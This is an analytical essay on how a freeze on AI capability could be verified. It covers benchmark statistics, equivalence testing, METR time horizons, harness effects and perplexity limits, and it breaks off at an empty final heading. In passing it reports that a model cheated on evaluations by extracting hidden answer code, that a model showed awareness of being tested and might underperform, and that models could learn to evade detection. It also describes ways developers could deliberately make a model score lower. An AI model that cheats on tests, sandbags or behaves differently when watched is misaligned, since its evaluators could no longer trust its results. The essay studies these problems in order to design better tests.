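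How much a single factor explains also depends on the choice of tests. *BenchScope* (2026) found that one component explained 50.5% of the variance within SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but only 16.5% within BigCodeBench, another programming test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models pattern puzzles that psychologists use on people. Scores on the picture version hardly correlated with the average of standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), although the group tested at most ten models. Zhu also predicted models' scores on a withheld test from their scores on the others, and with the best-fitting methods, several factors predicted slightly better than one.

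AI systems seem to have a general factor, and it is probably stronger than the human one. But all of these studies compare different models, whereas enforcing a freeze will often require judging changes in the same model.

### Changes within one model

Two variables can be related one way across a group and the opposite way within each member. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

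Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in both maths and memory, so the two abilities are perfectly correlated. The developer of the middle model then retrains it, and its maths score falls to 45 while its memory score rises to 60. The correlation across the three models is still 0.96, so a study of the group would find much the same common factor as before, even though the two abilities moved in opposite directions in the only model that changed.

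There is little direct evidence about single models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared saved versions of the same model from different points in pretraining. Performance on different datasets usually correlated weakly, though more strongly in larger models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tests measured whether a model generalised or fell back on memorised patterns, not broad abilities such as maths.

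Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between abilities is indirect and weaker than it looks. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others because, after he subtracted the common factor, 7 of 10 pairs of tests were negatively correlated. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, the remainders for each model have to add up to about zero, so they will correlate at roughly −0.25 on average whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) provides a better hint, though it also relies on comparisons between models. It found a single general factor on the Hugging Face leaderboard and, beyond that factor, a negative correlation between following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

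A freeze would also change the conditions that produced the general factor. Abilities rose together while developers were training larger models on more data, which tends to improve nearly everything. Under a freeze, a developer that wanted a better product would try to improve some abilities and offset those gains with losses in others. Past results are little help in predicting how much developers could trade one ability for another.

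### The choice of weights

Suppose a model's maths score falls from 60 to 55 and its memory score rises from 30 to 45. With equal weights, its overall ability rises from 45 to 50. With weights of 0.9 for maths and 0.1 for memory, it falls from 57 to 54. The two changes cancel out when maths has a weight of 0.75, so overall ability rises if the weight is lower and falls if it is higher. Further testing of the model would not show whether the weight should be above or below 0.75.

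The same problem arises whenever one ability rises and another falls, because some positive weights will then give a higher total and others a lower one. If every ability rises, the total rises under any positive weights. The choice of weights is therefore fairly unimportant for judging a much larger new model, which will probably be better at nearly everything, but it matters a great deal for tuning and other modest changes.

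Drafters could take the weights from factor analysis, which gives each test a loading that measures how closely the test follows the common factor. On Krakauer's five tests, the loadings are nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. With a sixth test, the programming test's loading drops to 0.20, while the loadings of the tests that rely most on knowledge stay between 0.44 and 0.47. That result is based on nine models, but a government that wanted more room for its coding models would still have an obvious reason to ask for a sixth test.

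The method of averaging also matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary mean lets high scores in some areas hide a complete failure in another. He recalculated the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues using a range of averages that give progressively more weight to low scores. He puts the ordinary means at 27 for GPT-4 and 58 for GPT-5, while his combined measure gives 7 and 24. The combined measure may better reflect how general the models are, but this kind of averaging could work badly in a freeze. Under the harmonic mean, the average in his range most sensitive to low scores, both models score 0 because neither has any long-term memory storage, so a freeze that used it would have registered no rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

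### A total, a profile or a list of dangers

The strictest rule forbids a rise in any ability on a list. It needs no weights, because it forbids any change that would raise the total under some set of weights. The model with the better memory would breach it, and so would a model that had only improved at recognising birdsong, if that were on the list. Each extra test also adds another chance of a false alarm. The rule misses any ability that isn't on the list. Burnell and colleagues point out that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack, such as perception by lidar (laser ranging), and expect them to gain more.

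A rule that capped only the weighted total would let developers offset any improvement, harmless or harmful, by making the model worse at something else. A company could make its model better at hacking, for example, if it also made it worse at processing music. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 could lose all 6 of its points for auditory processing, gain the 6 it lacked for working memory, and still total 57.

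Alternatively, a freeze could cover only specific dangers. The tests in Amodei's November proposal would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News. A short list like this leaves harmless abilities unrestricted and lets testers focus on the areas where a mistake would do the most harm. However, it misses any danger that nobody has foreseen, and Pachocki expects surprises. It is also hardly a freeze on cognitive ability, because a model could become far better at reasoning and planning and still comply if its scores in areas such as biology and hacking did not rise. The general factor suggests that keeping those scores flat would be difficult for a larger new model, but a developer might manage it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

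For a six-month freeze, the best choice seems to be a limit on a total score combined with tighter ceilings on a short list of dangerous abilities. The total would catch a new generation of models under almost any weights, and the ceilings would stop developers from offsetting gains in the listed abilities with losses elsewhere. Testers should also publish the full profile of scores so that outsiders can see which abilities have changed. The freeze could still permit a large gain in one unlisted ability, which is a drawback of allowing harmless specialist work. Drafters could use an existing single-number scale for the total, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons or log-perplexity, but the people who chose its tests, tasks or texts have already set the weights.

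### Borderline abilities

Speed is the hardest of these to place. Hendrycks and colleagues, following CHC theory, give it a tenth of their total. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on chips and networks, but they would still measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. If a freeze counted speed, an unchanged model would breach it as soon as its owner installed faster chips. It seems better to leave speed out and test each system without timing it, using the amount of computation it normally uses for a task. The exception is a listed danger where speed is part of the threat, such as breaking into a network before its defenders can react.

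The case for counting cost as a cognitive ability is even weaker, because a price cut does not make a model more intelligent. It does allow longer reasoning or more attempts on the same budget, which is the argument for including cost. But a ceiling on the whole system already covers both, so it need not cover the price cut itself.

Both frameworks include knowledge, and a model without it is of little use to a doctor. A strict freeze on knowledge would prevent developers from updating models with new drug warnings and changes in the law, but exempting knowledge would also exempt knowing how to culture a dangerous virus. Testers could allow for updates by asking only about information that was already public on the start date. Adding recent news to a model would then leave its score unchanged, while added expertise would raise the score and should count as an increase in capability.

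Persuasion should count as a cognitive ability, preferably as a listed danger, because it depends on working out what other people believe and want, which falls under social cognition in DeepMind's list. It also depends on the audience, since a model may persuade more people because they have come to trust it. Testers can remove most of the difference in audience by randomly assigning similar people to the old and new versions. Persuasion also depends on what a model tends to do, which Burnell and colleagues separate from what it can do. A developer could change that tendency by letting the model flatter its users.

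Burnell and colleagues classify tool use under generation and want testers to examine a system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Krakauer thinks taking the tools away is worse, and compares it to testing a literate person while forbidding them to write. The freeze should count a system's skill with tools and the developer's own upgrades to those tools, but not improvements in outside services such as search engines, because the developer does not control them.

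Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their framework, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators and sensors. Other tests cover planning and perception, which make up much of the thinking in robotics, and much of the rest of a robot's performance depends on its motors and grippers. Since the demand is to freeze cognitive ability, physical control should probably stay out of the total. Drafters who worry about armed drones could add piloting them to the list of dangers and test it on the same simulated aircraft before and after.

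## Showing by tests that ability has not risen

AI developers usually test a new model to show that it beats the old one. Under a freeze, they would have to show that the system they run in month five is no more capable than the one they registered on the start date. That is harder to prove, because a test that finds no improvement may just be too weak to detect one.

If the old version of a model gets about 60% right on a 50-question test, the new version would have to score about 16 points higher for the improvement to be statistically significant, because luck affects scores so much on such a short test. A developer that had raised its model's true score by 10 points would escape detection nearly three times out of four. If the rule required only that tests find no significant rise, developers would have an incentive to ask for the shortest possible test.

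### The equivalence test

An equivalence test requires the developer to rule out a rise in ability. Drug regulators use a two-sided version to check that a generic medicine is absorbed like the original. A freeze needs only a one-sided test, because it doesn't prohibit a model from getting worse.

Testers measure d, the new system's score minus the baseline system's, and its standard error SE, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rise is

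U = d + 1.645 × SE

and the developer passes if U is below the margin m. If the true rise is as large as the margin, the developer has only about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose each system answers its own 500 independent questions and gets 60% right. The standard error is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or 3.1 points, so U is 5.1 points. Two equal scores therefore rule out only a rise of more than about 5 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so ruling out a rise of 2 points takes about 3,200 questions per system. Many published comparisons are far less precise than this. *evalci* (2026) warns that a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise, even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

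Testing with 3,200 questions is also too few, because that number is enough only if the two scores are exactly equal. An unchanged system will beat its earlier score about half the time by luck, and with 3,200 questions almost any increase would make it fail. Testers would need about 7,400 questions to give an honest developer an 80% chance of passing.

Testers can reduce the effect of luck a good deal by giving both systems the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, as Miller recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Some questions are easier than others, but this variation largely cancels out when both systems answer the same ones. The remaining uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. For two unrelated systems that each score 60%, this would happen on 48% of questions. For versions of the same model, it should happen much less often.

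| Design, with a margin of 2 points | Questions needed if the scores come out equal | Questions needed to pass an unchanged system 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each system answers different questions | 3,200 | 7,400 |
| Same questions, systems split on 20% | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| Same questions, systems split on 10% | 700 | 1,500 |

Even an unchanged model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, because most models answer with some randomness. Testers can reduce this variation by averaging several attempts at each question, but extra attempts do not make up for having too few questions.

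All these calculations depend on an accurate standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, testers would need roughly three to six times as many questions as they thought. One common mistake is to count related questions as independent, when ten paraphrases of one question provide closer to one question's worth of information than ten.

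### Many abilities and many attempts

A freeze with separate ceilings for dangerous abilities needs a separate test for each one. If inspectors test 20 unchanged abilities and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They could bring the overall risk back to about 5% by lowering the risk on each test to 0.25%, but a real rise would then have to be larger to be detected. When *evalci* applied such corrections to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

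Equivalence tests shift this problem onto the developer. The other 19 tests don't help a developer that has raised one ability, because it must pass all 20. But an honest developer with an 80% chance of passing each test has only about a 1% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. To raise that chance to 90%, each ability would need nearly 9,000 shared questions, even if the systems' results differed on only 20% of them. This is a strong practical reason to keep the list of dangerous abilities short.

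Retakes make a model whose ability has risen more likely to pass. If its ability had risen by exactly the margin, it would have a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh questions. The rules should therefore limit retakes or combine the results of every attempt.

### What the leading scales could detect

Drafters might prefer to use a scale that people already follow. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind it. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, related by

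expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the available scores, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and rates only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

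In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so six months of normal progress would add about 7. Its table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two systems had equal scores and similar intervals, and their errors were independent, testers could rule out a rise of more than roughly four or five points, which is about four months' progress. Testers using the index would probably catch a developer that carried on as normal for the whole freeze, but they could easily miss one that improved its model for two months and then stopped.

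The index of an unchanged model can also shift slightly when new results for other models are added, because the software fits all the results jointly. For a freeze, testers would have to choose the benchmarks beforehand and fit the old and new systems together. They would also need the separate ceilings for dangerous abilities, because a specialised model can get a low index despite being very good in its field. Epoch already publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

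The time horizon is easier to understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

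chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the length of task at which the chance is one half. It measures how hard a task is and says nothing about how long the AI works on it, which is usually much less.

At a doubling time of four months, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold during a six-month freeze. At the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January for the period since 2024, it would grow about 4.2-fold. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same release ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. If two systems had equal measured horizons and independent errors of that size, comparing them would rule out only a rise of more than about 2.4-fold, or five months' progress at the slower pace. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February,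 was much wider, at 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

The main cause is a shortage of suitable tasks. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original set, although most frontier progress in 2025 fell in that range. Running each task six times only partly makes up for this. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeating those tasks gave METR almost no new information. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

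The new version METR released on 20 November adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That would be about a 3.2-fold rise in six months. Longer tasks should make the horizons of the best models less uncertain, but METR's researchers still put "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

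Faster progress makes a breach easier to detect because a larger rise is easier to distinguish from the same amount of noise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But testers would need access to unreleased models to benefit from this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

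If these scales exaggerate AI's ability, that is a serious problem for forecasting but matters less for a freeze, because a scale that exaggerates every model's ability by the same factor still shows whether one model is better than another. Some people doubt that the scales measure anything useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures on real work inside AI companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

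A bigger worry is that ability could rise in work the scales leave out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. If a developer's next model designed ten useful evaluations, that would be an important rise in ability, but a test containing only tasks whose answers can be checked automatically could miss it completely.

### One model, several scores

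When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

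If testers used the standard harness for the baseline and the adapter five months later, an unchanged model would seem to have gained 37 points. If they used the standard harness both times, OpenAI could build the adapter during the freeze without the gain showing up. Testers can separate the model's effect from the harness's by testing the old and new models in both harnesses. Any gain that the old model shares comes from the harness, though it still counts under a ceiling on the whole system.

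A common harness can also favour one company's models. ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, ranked GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and below it in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the first harness and 38.1% in the second, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. This matters more under a world ceiling, where testers have to compare rival companies' models, than under a developer ceiling.

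Scores can also depend on how testers treat cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
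| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The first and last differ by a factor of about 24, which is as much as the frontier gains in a year and a half if it doubles every four months. Under METR's usual rule, a developer could breach a freeze by making its model more honest, even if the model's skills had not changed. Any task it had cheated on would change from a failure to a success if it now solved the task properly. Testers should therefore compare both systems under all three rules, and read the transcripts when the rules lead to different conclusions.

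### Tests that wear out

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By the summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A test of the right difficulty can evidently detect a new generation of models easily, despite noise in the scores.

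A test does not stay at the right difficulty for long. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the Tier 4 mathematics test, so a successor with a perfect score would gain only 2.4 points. If the ceiling were set three points above Astra's score, no improvement in mathematics, however large, could breach it.

Faulty questions also hide progress, because a better model gets no credit for correct answers that the test rejects. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repairs, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The share across the whole test is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed.

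Companies that publish rankings replace worn-out tests, which is sensible but makes it harder to compare scores over the course of a freeze. In September, Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 57 to 53 and GPT-6 Astra's from 61 to 55 to 53. The changes to the index caused these drops, but a regulator comparing the published scores would have concluded that the models had become less capable.

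Contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, is harder to spot. If the baseline model learned the answers before the freeze, its score will be too high, and a more capable successor may show no rise. If only the new model was trained on them, its score will rise without a matching rise in ability. The software company noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may explain part of that gap, though the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

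### Ability that testers do not see

A high score is fairly good evidence that a system can do something, if it did not cheat or remember the answers. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or allowed it too little time. Such incomplete elicitation is tolerable in ordinary testing, but it is a much more serious problem for a freeze, which relies on scores not being high.

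Before measuring a model, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. It later checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. How well these steps work depends partly on the developer's help. Under a freeze, developers would want a high baseline score and low scores afterwards, so a company might help testers readily in month zero and very little in month five.

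Safeguards can lower scores too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the model's safety filters sent about 8% of tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most testers used an interface that returned a refusal when a question was filtered, and testers disagreed about whether to score a refusal as a failure. A developer that tightened its filters during a freeze could improve the underlying model without changing its public score. To detect the improvement, testers would need a version without the filters. OpenAI gave METR a similar version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR calls "railfree".

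Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Such a model may perform below its real ability, and asking more questions does not correct for this because it reduces only random error. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, but said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

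### A test protocol

The best available protocol tests the old and new systems side by side, on the same day and under the same conditions. Testers should retest the registered baseline systems each time rather than rely on published scores, which can change. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra and found that the FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and was back up to 83% a day later.

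Before the start date, the testers would write a large pool of secret questions, check them for faults and choose those that the baseline systems answer correctly about half the time. They would use fresh questions from the pool in each round and then retire them, because a developer whose servers run the model could record the questions. Artificial Analysis has similarly raised the hidden share of its tests from 20% to 45%. Deciding who should hold the questions and run the tests is part of designing the verification system.

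Testers would run both models with the same harness, tools and inference compute budget, then run them again in each developer's own harness. METR's experience suggests that a round of testing would take at least one or two weeks, so several would fit into six months. The margin, the treatment of cheating and the number of retakes should be set in writing before anyone sees a result.

Two checks from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* would show whether the test works. In a null test, the testers enter the baseline system twice under different labels and should find no difference. They should also enter a system they know to be slightly better, such as the baseline model with twice the thinking time if earlier trials have shown that this helps. If they can't detect that improvement, a pass is only weak evidence that another system's ability has not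 risen.

Many results will be inconclusive because the margin falls inside the range of plausible rises. Since the developer must show that ability has not risen, the rules should require it to withdraw the new version until a larger test settles the matter. To avoid unfairly leaving customers with nothing to use, the developer can go back to its registered copy from the start date, which complies by definition.

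## Perplexity as a common yardstick

Question-based tests are noisy and become less useful as models improve. Jakub Pachocki would rather track how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI has done for years. In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, he proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross these limits until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. His one example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

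This is a capability cap, but the same measure could define a six-month freeze, during which nobody may train a model that predicts text better than the best one that existed at the start. Larsen, Lifland and Westover examined nearly this rule for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They would welcome it but think other ways of slowing AI are better.

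### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, testers take a text that it did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

where the sum runs over all N tokens and the logarithm is usually the natural one. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so L is about 1.03. A model that was certain of every token, and always right, would score 0.

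Perplexity is e^L, which is 2.8 in this example. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both L and perplexity.

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. Compression software can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make the file smaller. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor.

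### Prediction as a sign of ability

Almost any knowledge helps a model to predict some text. A model will predict the next line of a program better if it has worked out what the program does, and the end of a proof better if it can follow the argument. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's intelligence in this way. He adds that OpenAI has kept the same basic measure while benchmarks have changed. Giving GPT-2 most modern tests would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the ones in use when GPT-2 was new.

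The evidence is mostly that loss fell while ability rose. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but doubts it shows that lower loss causes particular abilities, because everything about these models was improving at the same time. According to the news site PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. For example, if a mistake is common in the text, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

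An average over tokens also hides where an improvement came from. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a familiar name. Suppose two models' average losses each fall by 0.15. The first model improves only on the hardest 5% of tokens. Its loss on those falls by 3 on average, so it gives each of them about 20 times the probability it did before. The second improves equally on every token, which raises the probability of each by only about 16%. The first has probably learned something important, while the second may just have adapted to the style of the text.

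### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and linked several levels to abilities that appeared there.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
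| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot name |

The differences look tiny. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the model that solved the mathematics problems assigned it about 47%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a cap at a level no model has reached. A freeze avoids it by setting the limit at a level whose abilities people have already begun to see.

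All these scores come from one kind of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. It may also be a poor guide to newer models' ability in medicine or persuasion. A developer could improve the score by training on more code in a similar style, even if the model never saw the test files.

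The scores have recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had released figures for, excluding its unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small.

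If the acceleration is real, it makes the margin harder to choose. A margin of 0.01 would have allowed more than five months of progress at the old rate but allows only about three weeks at the new one. Six months at the new rate would lower loss by about 0.08, enough to take a model from 0.76 to 0.68, where Pachocki expects the next surprises.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. It can't be zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a new file. Suppose this floor were 0.60 for OpenAI's code. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.68 to 0.64 would remove half of it. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a margin that is safe now could be too large in a later freeze.

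### What makes it attractive for a freeze

Testers can measure loss precisely because every token works like a small exam question. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens were independent, a text of a million tokens would be enough to measure L to within about 0.003. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so testers would need more text, but text is much cheaper than questions that experts have to write and check.

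Developers can also measure the loss of saved versions during a training run, so a company that meant to obey the rule could stop before it exceeded the limit. It would find out most of a finished system's abilities only after training. Even Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a critic of the proposal, calls loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

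Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was the right metric for pacing but preferred it to a limit on computation alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, and a perplexity limit would account for those gains while a FLOP limit would not.

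### A perplexity freeze in 2023

Suppose governments had frozen perplexity when GPT-4 came out, barring models from scoring below 0.90, just under GPT-4's score of about 0.91. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's base models barely improved on that score until after GPT-5.2, so the freeze would have done little to stop reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity.

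Kaplan quantified this by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Verdict with the line at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
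| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The line would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o, which affects part of this argument. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens and the published scores do not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the base model would have improved. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is still valid if all three share a tokenizer, and it is stronger evidence against perplexity as a yardstick. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points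 while loss fell by 0.002.

A perplexity freeze would restrain OpenAI more today than it would have in 2023. Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so the freeze would at least block the next generation of base models. Developers could still improve their existing base models. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that these are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the freeze.

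Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If a training task rewards the wrong thing, the model can learn to chase scores or pursue goals its makers never intended. According to IT之家, he supports his preference for larger base models with results from Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). The evidence is weaker than it looks, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because more capable models are also better at noticing when they are being tested and may behave well for that reason.

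### Making a good model look bad

Under a freeze, a developer would want its new model's loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model's perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

A subtler version would raise the loss on only a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a certain type, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of e^(−100). The average loss would rise by 0.1, making a model at 0.76 look like one at 0.86, but the model would do most tasks almost as well. Testers could check whether a few tokens account for most of the loss.

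Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the training code and data, and give suspect models a short burst of extra training to bring out any ability that a company had hidden. They think auditors would notice egregious cheating. Cases where nobody can tell whether a change is a trick are harder. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, or to filling in gaps.

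People disagree about how easily perplexity can be manipulated compared with other measures. Replying to David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Manheim thought a base model's perplexity was harder to manipulate than most plausible metrics, though he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score on one dataset if it wanted to. If Manheim is right, keeping the test text secret should help a great deal.

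### Comparing laboratories

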